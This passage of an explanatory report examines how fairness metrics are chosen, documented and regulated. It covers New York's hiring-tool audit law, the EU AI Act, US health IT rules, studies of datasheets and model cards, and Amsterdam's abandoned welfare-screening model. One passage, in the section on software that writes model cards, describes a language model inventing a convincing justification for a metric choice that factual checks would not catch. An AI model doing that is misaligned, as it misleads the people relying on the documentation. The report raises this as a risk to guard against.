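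The lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Applicants may also not know that software rejected them, or whether the employer should have audited it. The 17 cases were unproven potential breaches, but even if only a few were real, the department had missed most of them.

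The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and asking for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Its published cases still show little sign of this. In May 2026, the new commissioner listed his enforcement work in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026). The list included action against delivery apps, restaurant franchisees, a used car dealer and several employment agencies, but no cases under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warned employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk.

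That warning is reasonable, because the department is growing. Levine reported 409 staff in May and funding for up to 561, the most it has ever had. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The next month, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list the automated hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such hiring tools affect employees, and a committee is considering New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), which would create an office of AI oversight inside the department.

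Federal policy has moved the other way. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Goldberg Segalla's *As Artificial Intelligence Becomes More Self-Regulated on Federal Level* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Labor removed their guidance on AI from their websites. New York's duty to audit and publish does not depend on either agency. But an employer that posts a ratio of 0.40 now has less reason to fear a federal investigation, which reduces both the risk of publishing and the pressure to improve the tool. Workers can still bring claims under federal, state or city law.

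Other states have not copied the fixed metric. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, effective from October 2027, that requires employers to tell applicants about a tool and the data it uses but does not require bias audits. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. An employer in either state would be wise to test its tools, but it has to work out for itself which metric a court would find convincing.

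### What the EU AI Act asks of providers

The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and for assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the lender's model. If the lender built the model for its own use, it would count as the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. Four parts of the Act are relevant to fairness metrics.

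| Provision | What the provider must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them | How to measure bias, and how much is too much |
| Article 13 | Give customers instructions that cover, "when appropriate", performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" | When this is appropriate, and which groups to report |
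| Article 15 | State "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions | Whether to report differences between groups |
| Annex IV | Record the metrics used for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", and describe "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system" | Whether "performance metrics" includes fairness metrics |

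Annex IV lists what the technical file must contain. The last of its requirements in the table comes closest to a legal duty to justify the choice of metric. The lender's sample entry would satisfy it well, because it gives reasons for choosing equal opportunity over the alternatives.

The wording also allows a much less detailed answer. A provider could read "performance metrics" as accuracy alone and write that AUC is appropriate because the model ranks applicants. It could then name a metric for discriminatory impacts elsewhere in the file, perhaps equal opportunity, without explaining that choice. A regulator could reply that a measure of discriminatory impact is also a measure of performance. That seems the better reading, since the same annex requires accuracy figures for particular groups. Until a regulator or court settles the matter, a careful provider should justify both choices.

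Article 10 of the EU AI Act eases the GDPR's general ban on processing data such as ethnicity. Providers of high-risk systems may process such data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This lets them calculate fairness metrics that require such data, but it doesn't oblige anyone to disclose their data.

Few outsiders will see the reasoning, because the provider does not have to publish the technical file, though regulators can demand it. For hiring and credit systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance before release. An applicant refused a loan could not look up which metric the lender used, whereas a job seeker in New York can at least read the impact ratio if the employer has posted it.

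Harmonised standards could make the duties more specific. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the EU has published a reference to it. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. A planned standard on managing bias could specify how providers should calculate and report a metric, but a general standard is unlikely to settle whether a lender should care more about refusing people who would have repaid or about unequal approval rates.

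The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers therefore have no legal duty yet to complete these files, and nobody can say how many will give a real reason for choosing the metric.

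### Disclosure to hospitals

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology issued the HTI-1 rule in December 2023. The rule covers fairness metrics through its requirements for medical software. Most American hospitals use electronic health record systems certified by the US government, and many of these systems include models that predict, for example, which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Since the start of 2025, developers that supply such models with their certified software have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", which are facts about how a model was made and tested.

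The attributes cover much the same ground as a model card, including the model's purpose, its output, uses to avoid, the input data and how well the training data represent the patients. On fairness, the developer must describe its approach to making the output fair and reducing bias, and report the model's fairness on test data from the same source as the training data. Other attributes cover fairness on data from elsewhere and on the hospital's own data, but for these the software may indicate that no information is available.

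Each developer decides what "fairness" means in its entry. One developer might report that its sepsis model has equal true positive rates across racial groups, while a competitor reports equal positive predictive values. A hospital choosing between the models could not compare the two figures, and neither entry would show its model's result on the other metric.

Such a list might have helped with the hospital algorithm that predicted medical spending. An entry on its calibration would have looked reassuring, but the developer would also have had to list its output as predicted spending and its purpose as finding patients who need more care. A doctor who read both entries might have noticed the mismatch.

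Developers may not have to keep providing these facts. In December 2025, the same office published HTI-5, a deregulatory proposal that would remove the source attributes from the certification requirements. The office can change a certification requirement only through a final rule, so the proposal did not itself withdraw them. Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts, as some buyers of hiring tools do, but a small hospital has less power than a federal regulator to make developers provide it.

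### Is it better to fix the metric or leave it open?

New York's approach makes an employer's work easier to check, because the law lists what the employer must calculate and post. The Comptroller's staff could therefore review the same 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. An EU technical file would be harder for a second reviewer to check, because two competent people could disagree about whether the lender's reasons for choosing equal opportunity were adequate without either being mistaken.

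A fixed metric also limits fairness hacking. An employer cannot replace a poor impact ratio with a good true positive rate in its summary, although it can still influence the result through its choice of data, pooling, or the weight it gives the tool. Under the AI Act or HTI-1, a developer that tests several metrics can present the most favourable one if it can write a plausible reason for it.

The city's metric may measure the wrong thing. For a tool that invites people to apply for a job, unequal selection rates are probably close to the harm that matters. For a test that predicts whether a surgeon will operate safely, an employer would also want to know whether the scores were equally accurate for men and women, but Local Law 144 does not require this to be measured. The formula for scores can even miss the harm it was designed to detect, as the example with 20 interviews showed.

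In *Remarks as Prepared*, Levine (2026) argued that governments should set clear limits on powerful companies, such as the city's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, because workers and consumers cannot protect themselves by reading more disclosures. The speech was about pay and prices, but applied to hiring tools, the argument would support requiring a minimum impact ratio rather than only requiring employers to publish the ratio. A minimum would be easy to enforce, but a limit of 0.80 would not distinguish an employer with an arbitrary test from one whose applicants differed in a qualification the job required. US employment law treats a low ratio as grounds for further scrutiny, then lets the employer try to justify its procedure. This process is slower than applying a fixed limit and needs officials who can judge the justification.

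A law could combine the two approaches. It could require every organisation to publish the same few counts for each group: how many people applied, how many were selected and, where known, how many of those selected turned out well. Readers could use these to calculate selection rates, impact ratios and predictive parity, with confidence intervals. The organisation would also have to name the metric it considered most important and explain why. In the lender's case, readers could calculate the ratio of 0.40 whatever metric the lender preferred, and the lender could defend the gap in its explanation.

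Such a law would still need a better way to decide who has to comply. The formula was the clearest part of New York's law, but the student investigators found audit results from only 18 of 391 employers. If every employer above a certain size had to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and file any audit in a public register, people could at least tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no tool or has failed to comply.

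## Whether documentation changes what practitioners decide

Rules like the EU AI Act's technical file requirement exist partly in the hope that people who must write down their choices will make better ones. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, looked for evidence in 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, some of which tested those frameworks. They found little that directly links documentation to better governance.

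They did find four ways documentation could help. Later users could learn from a datasheet or model card what a dataset or model is suitable for. Engineers, lawyers and managers could use it as a basis for discussion. Writing or reading it could prompt people to think about who might be harmed. It could also improve development and governance more generally, because teams would have to justify their choices and auditors would have a record to check.

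Few of the 37 frameworks had been tested to see whether they change practitioners' decisions. For 26 of them, the only evaluation that Winecoff and Bogen list is a feasibility analysis, in which someone fills in the form for a real or imaginary system. This can show that the form is workable in principle, but not that anyone made a different decision because of it. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for relevance instead of searching systematically, so they may have missed some studies.

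### What engineers noticed with a datasheet

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020; journal version 2021), Boyd tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants, eight of them students, had an average of three and a half years of experience. Boyd gave them all a project description and 171 photographs, and randomly assigned 11 to receive a datasheet as well.

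In the project, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces on its security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately skewed the photographs towards white men, so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. The datasheet documented this imbalance and the fact that the people in the photographs might not have consented to their publication.

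Participants spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and planning what to do next, thinking aloud while Boyd recorded their voices and screens. In an interview afterwards, Boyd first asked general questions about the plan and its limits, then asked directly about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
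| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Of the people with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference favors the datasheet, but the groups are small. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.22. If the datasheet had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The earlier formula for the difference between two groups gives a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to 69 percentage points. A study would need at least 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points.

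The comparison has other weaknesses. The datasheet mentioned the imbalance and the lack of consent, so some participants may only have repeated what they had read. Boyd also classified their comments while watching the screen recordings, which showed who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias may have been on participants' minds anyway. That could have made the datasheet seem less useful than it would at other times.

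Participants' use of the datasheet is at least encouraging. Ten of the 11 opened it without being told to, and four of the seven who raised an issue unprompted first did so while reading it. One participant read the whole datasheet but at first joked that much of it didn't matter for the task. The same participant said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" on reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs.

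When asked in the interview, 11 of the 12 people who had not raised an ethical issue while working named one. Asking engineers about ethical issues might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with far less work. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because engineers who see the same question on every form may get into the habit of answering "no".

Forming a plan was harder, with or without a datasheet. Participants often changed their minds, and they disagreed about what a better set of photographs would look like. Some named more than one goal. Four wanted the set to reflect the shops' location or customers, four wanted equal numbers from each group, two wanted it to match the US population, and one wanted it to match the population of criminals. Two wanted whatever mixture would make the software about equally accurate for each group. Only equal accuracy is a fairness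 metric in the sense used here, and a team that chose it would still have to decide whether false alarms or missed matches were worse.

One result hints that the datasheet affected decisions as well as awareness. Four people considered looking for a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet (Fisher test, p ≈ 0.04). But this is one of many comparisons possible after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new study before anyone relies on it. One person without a datasheet considered the more drastic step of stopping the project altogether. Nobody in the experiment had to choose a fairness metric.

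### Prompts for people who write model cards

DocML, a tool for writing model cards, is designed to influence the person writing the card, whereas a datasheet reaches most readers after someone else has finished it. DocML is an extension to JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, explains each one when the user points at it, and links to good examples. If the user tries to export a card with empty sections, it suggests filling them in.

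In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned eight data scientists to work with DocML and eight to work without it. All 16 learned about model cards beforehand and received an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places. They then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and improved the card. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card to match.

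Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations to the card, and none of the eight without it did. One of the three described the model's sensitive features and its possible impact on two groups of people. The other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. However, a technical fault kept one of these three from using DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool can't have influenced that person much. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.20 with or without this participant.

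DocML did not make people better at finding mistakes. Each card had three errors, so each group had 24 to correct. The group with DocML corrected nine and the group without it corrected ten. Six of the eight people with the tool read its explanations, including those for the sections on factors and fairness, so it seems to have directed their attention. Bhat and colleagues accept that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, since they had just reminded everybody about model cards. They did not test whether writing about race led anyone to reconsider using it in the model.

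A model card may be an incomplete record of the ethical problems its developers considered. Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, interviewed eight people who each imagined developing a model in one of two scenarios, such as deciding on loan applications. A related paper, *Using model cards for ethical reflection*, describes sessions about loans and university admissions in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they recorded. Without a comparison group, such interviews cannot show whether the card prompted the reflection. A specific question, such as which metrics the developer rejected, would probably leave less room for omissions than a general heading like "ethical considerations".

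Researchers could test directly whether documentation changes the choice of a fairness metric by giving teams the lender's 2,000 applications and one of two forms. The short form would ask only for fairness results, while the long one would also ask which error is most serious and why the team rejected the alternatives. Judges who didn't know which form a team had used could assess whether its metric suited the decision. If 30% of teams made a suitable choice with the short form and 50% with the long one, the study would need about 90 teams per form to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The experiment with Boyd's datasheet had 23 people in total, and the one with DocML had 16.

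### What happened when models got better cards

Liang and colleagues tested documentation outside the laboratory by adding detailed model cards to 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote the new cards, which took about 40 minutes each and averaged almost 600 words. The researchers then compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added.

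Downloads can rise or fall for many reasons, so the researchers also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in downloads for the comparison models from the change for the models with new cards. The result estimates the effect of the cards, provided that downloads for both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

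Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison models. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the holiday, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks of both uploads and affected the comparison models too. Detailed cards may increase downloads, but the effect is uncertain.

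Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that anyone had made a fairer choice. Download counts do not record whether users read the card, which other models they considered, or how they used the one they picked. People may download a model more often simply because its card explains how to run it.

An accurate model card should sometimes reduce downloads. Suppose a card shows that a credit model refuses 20% of the people who would repay in one group and 44% in another. A bank might then choose a model with a smaller gap. The card would have informed the bank's choice, but it would have failed by this experiment's measure, which was downloads. A better study would offer users several models, randomly vary whether the cards include results for each group, and record which model people choose for a specific decision.

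### What readers do with cards and labels

More recent experiments have looked at how well people can use documentation. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public either a short card or a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system. The participants had to write an email supporting or opposing the system, much as a compliance expert might write to an ethics committee. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

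This is useful to know for a lender whose risk committee has little time and perhaps no statistician. But the experiment only compared two documentation formats, so it could not show the effect of having no documentation. Also, a well-written email does not necessarily recommend a good decision.

Shorter documents have drawbacks too. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study by Bracamonte and others in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short version. They also cite evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The lender could therefore write that it refuses 20 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, instead of reporting a true positive rate of 0.80.

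Simplifying the wording of documentation may not be enough. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which many non-technical practitioners could not correctly identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Someone who misunderstands the purpose is unlikely to be able to judge whether the fairness metric suits it. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) proposes cards that let analysts without machine learning training explore the documentation and try out the model.

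Experiments with patients have mostly measured trust. Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, describes a survey experiment with 3,000 US adults in which better AI performance had the strongest association with trust. Trust was also higher when people were told that the training data were representative. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports two experiments with labels for an AI device used in cardiology. Patients cared most about oversight by a health professional, regulatory approval, high performance and what the AI added to their care. They cared less about whether the developer had validated the device on external or internal data.

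That last result is a reason to be cautious about relying on patients to spot unfairness. A device can work equally well for men and women in its developer's data and still work less well for women than for men at another hospital. An informative label should make people trust such a device less, so increasing trust is the wrong goal for its label.

Extra information may not protect even expert users such as clinicians from a biased model. Healthcare Dive reports on an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with help from a standard AI model, and by 4.4 points when they also saw image-based explanations of its output. A systematically biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of this loss, an improvement that could have been due to chance. The experiment did not test model cards. A hospital that read about the bias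 before buying the model might do better, because it could choose another product instead of relying on clinicians to notice errors in each case.

### Why authors leave the important parts thin

A 2022 study of practitioners by Heger and colleagues, included in Winecoff and Bogen's review, helps explain why people often fill in good forms poorly. The practitioners saw benefits in documentation, such as making datasets easier to find, but many only glanced at existing documents before arranging a meeting to ask questions. They were often more concerned with following company policy than with ethics, and did not necessarily connect the questions on a form with harm to anyone. Without a clear audience in mind, they tended to write what their own team needed.

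The people who write documentation often don't benefit from it. At the lender, an engineer might spend a day explaining why true positive rates matter more than selection rates. The risk committee and the next team to use the model would benefit, but the engineer's promotion would probably depend on building products. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations seldom make documentation a priority unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it. Their finding is a good argument for a legal duty to document, although an engineer who cares only about compliance may put no more thought into the form than the law requires.

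Lack of time makes the problem worse. Some practitioners leave questions blank or copy text from earlier documents, even ones about different systems. Copying is especially risky when justifying a metric. If the lender reused its reasoning about personal loans for a model that approves overdrafts, the text might look sensible but describe the wrong harms. Practitioners who put off writing also forget details and have to reconstruct them later.

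Short documents leave little room for reasons. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a card by 2025, but that half of those cards were no longer than about 238 words. The lender's specimen entry, which covers only one choice, is longer than that.

Winecoff and Bogen cite research in which some practitioners misunderstood how bias could arise in their work and so wrote, incorrectly, that it was not relevant. Others feel unqualified to predict how people will use a model, or worry that readers will think a list of known harms is complete. Winecoff and Bogen add that fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could plausibly discourage people who write documentation. A company could ease that fear by keeping a fuller internal record, but outsiders would then have to trust its public summary.

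An engineer who finds and documents a problem may still be unable to fix it. The review describes an ethnographic study of an organisation that labelled data about people. The staff understood that identity is complicated, but the organisation recorded race in a few mutually exclusive categories. Business demands largely determined how it documented the data. A developer who later used such data could compare only the groups the business had chosen to record. Better questions on the form would not have changed this unless someone with authority over the labels had to answer them.

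A bank that buys a model from another company may have no way to ask the developers what a vague sentence in the model card means, whereas colleagues could clear it up in a meeting. The bank could make answering such questions a condition of the purchase.

### When software writes the card

Practitioners often want software to do as much of the documentation as possible. Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, can report statistics and test results directly from a developer's code. Bhat and colleagues found hardly any sign of its use on GitHub. They suspect this is because it offers little help with the sections on intentions, concerns and ethics, which people have to write themselves.

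Language models can also draft those sections. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) used one to generate cards for 48 models on Hugging Face from each model's files and any associated paper. They found 26 of the cards (54%) entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. Some errors came from speculation, and others from citations that did not match the text. The generated cards differed more from the originals in sections that call for interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

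This is a good result for factual description, but the test used unusually well-documented models. Toma and colleagues chose them from the most popular models on the site and required each to have a card of at least 1,000 words. Papers were also the most valuable source of information. The method may therefore work less well for obscure models with no paper, which are the most likely to lack a card. Newer language models will probably make fewer factual errors, but they will still need source material.

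The reason for choosing a fairness metric often appears nowhere in the code or the test results. A language model could summarise the arguments accurately if the lender kept minutes of the meeting at which it chose equal opportunity. Without a record, the language model could still write a convincing justification, and a reader could not tell that it was invented. Checking the model card for factual errors would not reveal the invention, because each statement about the metric could be true.

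Partial automation can also leave outdated explanations beside current results. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts people write by hand, which tend to matter most for managing risk, may go out of date as a system changes. The lender's software could update the true positive rates every month while the explanation still referred to last year's applicants. It would be better for the software to flag any large change in the model's use, the groups or the base rates, and withhold the updated card until the head of personal lending had confirmed or rewritten the explanation.

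## Whether outcomes change for the people affected

A better model card helps a loan applicant only if someone acts on it. An outcome here means a change in a model's errors, such as fewer wrongful refusals in group B, or in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a visit from an investigator. Boyd's experiment measured what engineers noticed and planned, but neither kind of outcome.

Organisations also seldom introduce documentation without changing other things. One that starts writing model cards may hire an auditor, get bad press and buy better data in the same year, and any of these could reduce errors even if the cards had no effect. The evidence below comes from a city that documented a welfare model thoroughly and then tried it on real applicants, an experiment that gave some engineers better data and others only written warnings, and a public audit of commercial software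 that involved no model cards.

### Amsterdam chooses a metric

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or make a home visit. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over this first screening. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

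Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and completed both a data protection assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment described earlier.

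Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's choice of metric and recalculates the results. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of a group that the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so that burden should fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, as too concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. The punitive branch of the decision tree in the city's own handbook includes the same metric.

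These are the results for the first version of the model.

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged (selection rate) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

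Non-Dutch applicants come off worse on the first three metrics and Dutch applicants on the last. The city's justification is a good one by the standards of most model cards, because it names a harm and rejects an alternative for a stated reason. But the metric has a drawback. If p is a group's base rate, here the share of applications that do warrant investigation, then:

False positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

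The table implies that p was about 0.47 for Dutch applicants and 0.60 for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7%, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have been 0.137/0.40, or about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been more likely to be investigated, even though the model passed the city's test. The values of p are doubtful because they depend on staff judgements that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

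### What the clients' council objected to

In autumn 2021 the project team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory and that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

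The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Members of the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

The Participation Council's advice improved the model, at least by the council's own standards. But most of the council's objections were unrelated to the choice of fairness metric. It thought the city should not score welfare applicants at all, and no choice of metric can resolve that objection. A form for recording which groups to compare, and how, is based on the assumption that the system should exist.

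### The first test and the correction

The city next ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and asked experts to re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers made mistakes more often on applications from women and Dutch nationals.

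To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, giving some records more influence than others. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the remaining applications. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and problems with an application. After retraining, the false positive shares of the two groups were almost the same.

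The correction narrowed the gap the city was measuring but made others worse. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and that full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were put at a greater disadvantage. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. A team that cannot close every gap may still be able to narrow several at once, so the journalists go a little too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

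### The live pilot

The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ended that summer. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and investigators could now act on its advice. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the gaps in the first test. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

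The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off suited training data in which problems were more common than in the population. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city could have raised the cut-off.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal, and some of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The earlier formula for differences between groups would give a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 5 percentage points for the gap. The pilot was probably too small to show whether a gap of that size was real, or to show that the model was fair.

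The city had decided to continue only if it could rule out unintended discrimination, and it could not. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, although the project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed with the decision the following April. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

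The city's account of the pilot, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable than the journalists'. According to the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance seems more reliable because they worked from tables of results for each group that the city calculated for them. But they could not inspect individual records, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

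### What the city's records made possible

The records made outside scrutiny much easier. When the journalists asked for the documents, code and data in January 2023, the city complied at once, whereas requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. With the code and the results for each group, they could calculate metrics that the city had not chosen and find the problem with parents. Rotterdam had told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, so they had no equivalent analysis to check there.

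The written metric and the condition for continuing also made the bad result hard to explain away. Without them, a team could have cited the false discovery rate, or the retrained model's good results before the pilot, and asked for another year.

But the paperwork didn't protect the people in the pilot. Every assessment used old applications, so none could show how the model would behave on new ones. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, had also warned that reweighting by nationality might not reduce unfairness to migrant women. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project.

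The public record of Smart Check is now misleading. Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms on a government website, the Algorithm Register, and its entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. But when the city last changed the entry, in September 2025, it left in the claims that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice and judges applications better than staff do. Both claims date from before the pilot, so a reader can learn from them why the city was hopeful, but not what happened.

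It is hard to say whether welfare applicants ended up better off. They no longer face a model that may discriminate, but the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions had shown bias in its own test. By June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times. One also cannot credit the documents with stopping the pilot. Groot Wassink acted after a poor live test and de Zwart's negative advice, in a country where the childcare benefits scandal had brought down a government. Given the same test results, he might well have made the same decision without the impact assessments.

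### Warnings compared with better data

Unlike the Amsterdam case, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) had a comparison group. The researchers had about 400 machine learning engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from details on a job application, then apply them to 20,000 new people. Most of the engineers were taking a university course, where the task counted towards their grade, and 60 were freelancers. The true test scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could measure every algorithm's errors.

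Cowgill and Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions. According to their registration of *Biased Programmers?* (2019), the flawed training data had a realistic sampling bias against women.

| What the engineers received | Effect on prediction errors | Nearest kind of documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | Comparison group | None |
| Representative data | Less bias | None, though a datasheet might lead a team to look for such data |
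| Flawed data and a reminder that it might be biased | Better accuracy, mainly from less random error and not from less bias | A general warning in a datasheet, or a prompt in a model card tool |
| Flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice; most did not follow it, and their algorithms did worse than those of engineers given only the reminder | Detailed guidance, such as a handbook |

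An algorithm can become more accurate without becoming fairer, which matters when interpreting the result for the reminder. The average squared error of a set of predictions is the square of the bias (the average amount by which they are too high or too low) plus the variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose an algorithm underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the average squared error falls by 35%, to 10² + 15² = 325, but the algorithm still underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average.

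About two-thirds of the benefit of better data came from the data themselves. The other third came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives when they had good data, presumably because an extra hour of work then achieved more. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms. However, men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman gave better results than averaging those of two men.

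These results are discouraging for documentation that only warns people about possible bias. They are less conclusive about a good datasheet, which can give the sampling rates an engineer needs to correct for bias. The experiment tested only a reminder that bias was possible, without that information. It also did not ask anyone to write a document or choose a fairness metric.

The conditions were unusually favourable in one respect, because the researchers graded the algorithms on a representative sample, so engineers who corrected the bias could expect a better mark. In a company, the test data often have the same flaw as the training data, and an engineer who ignores a warning may never see the consequences. However, the students had only 1.2 years of experience on average, and a specialist might make better use of technical advice. The study measured a model's errors on past survey participants,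 and the predictions did not affect anyone's employment.

### Publishing error rates by company

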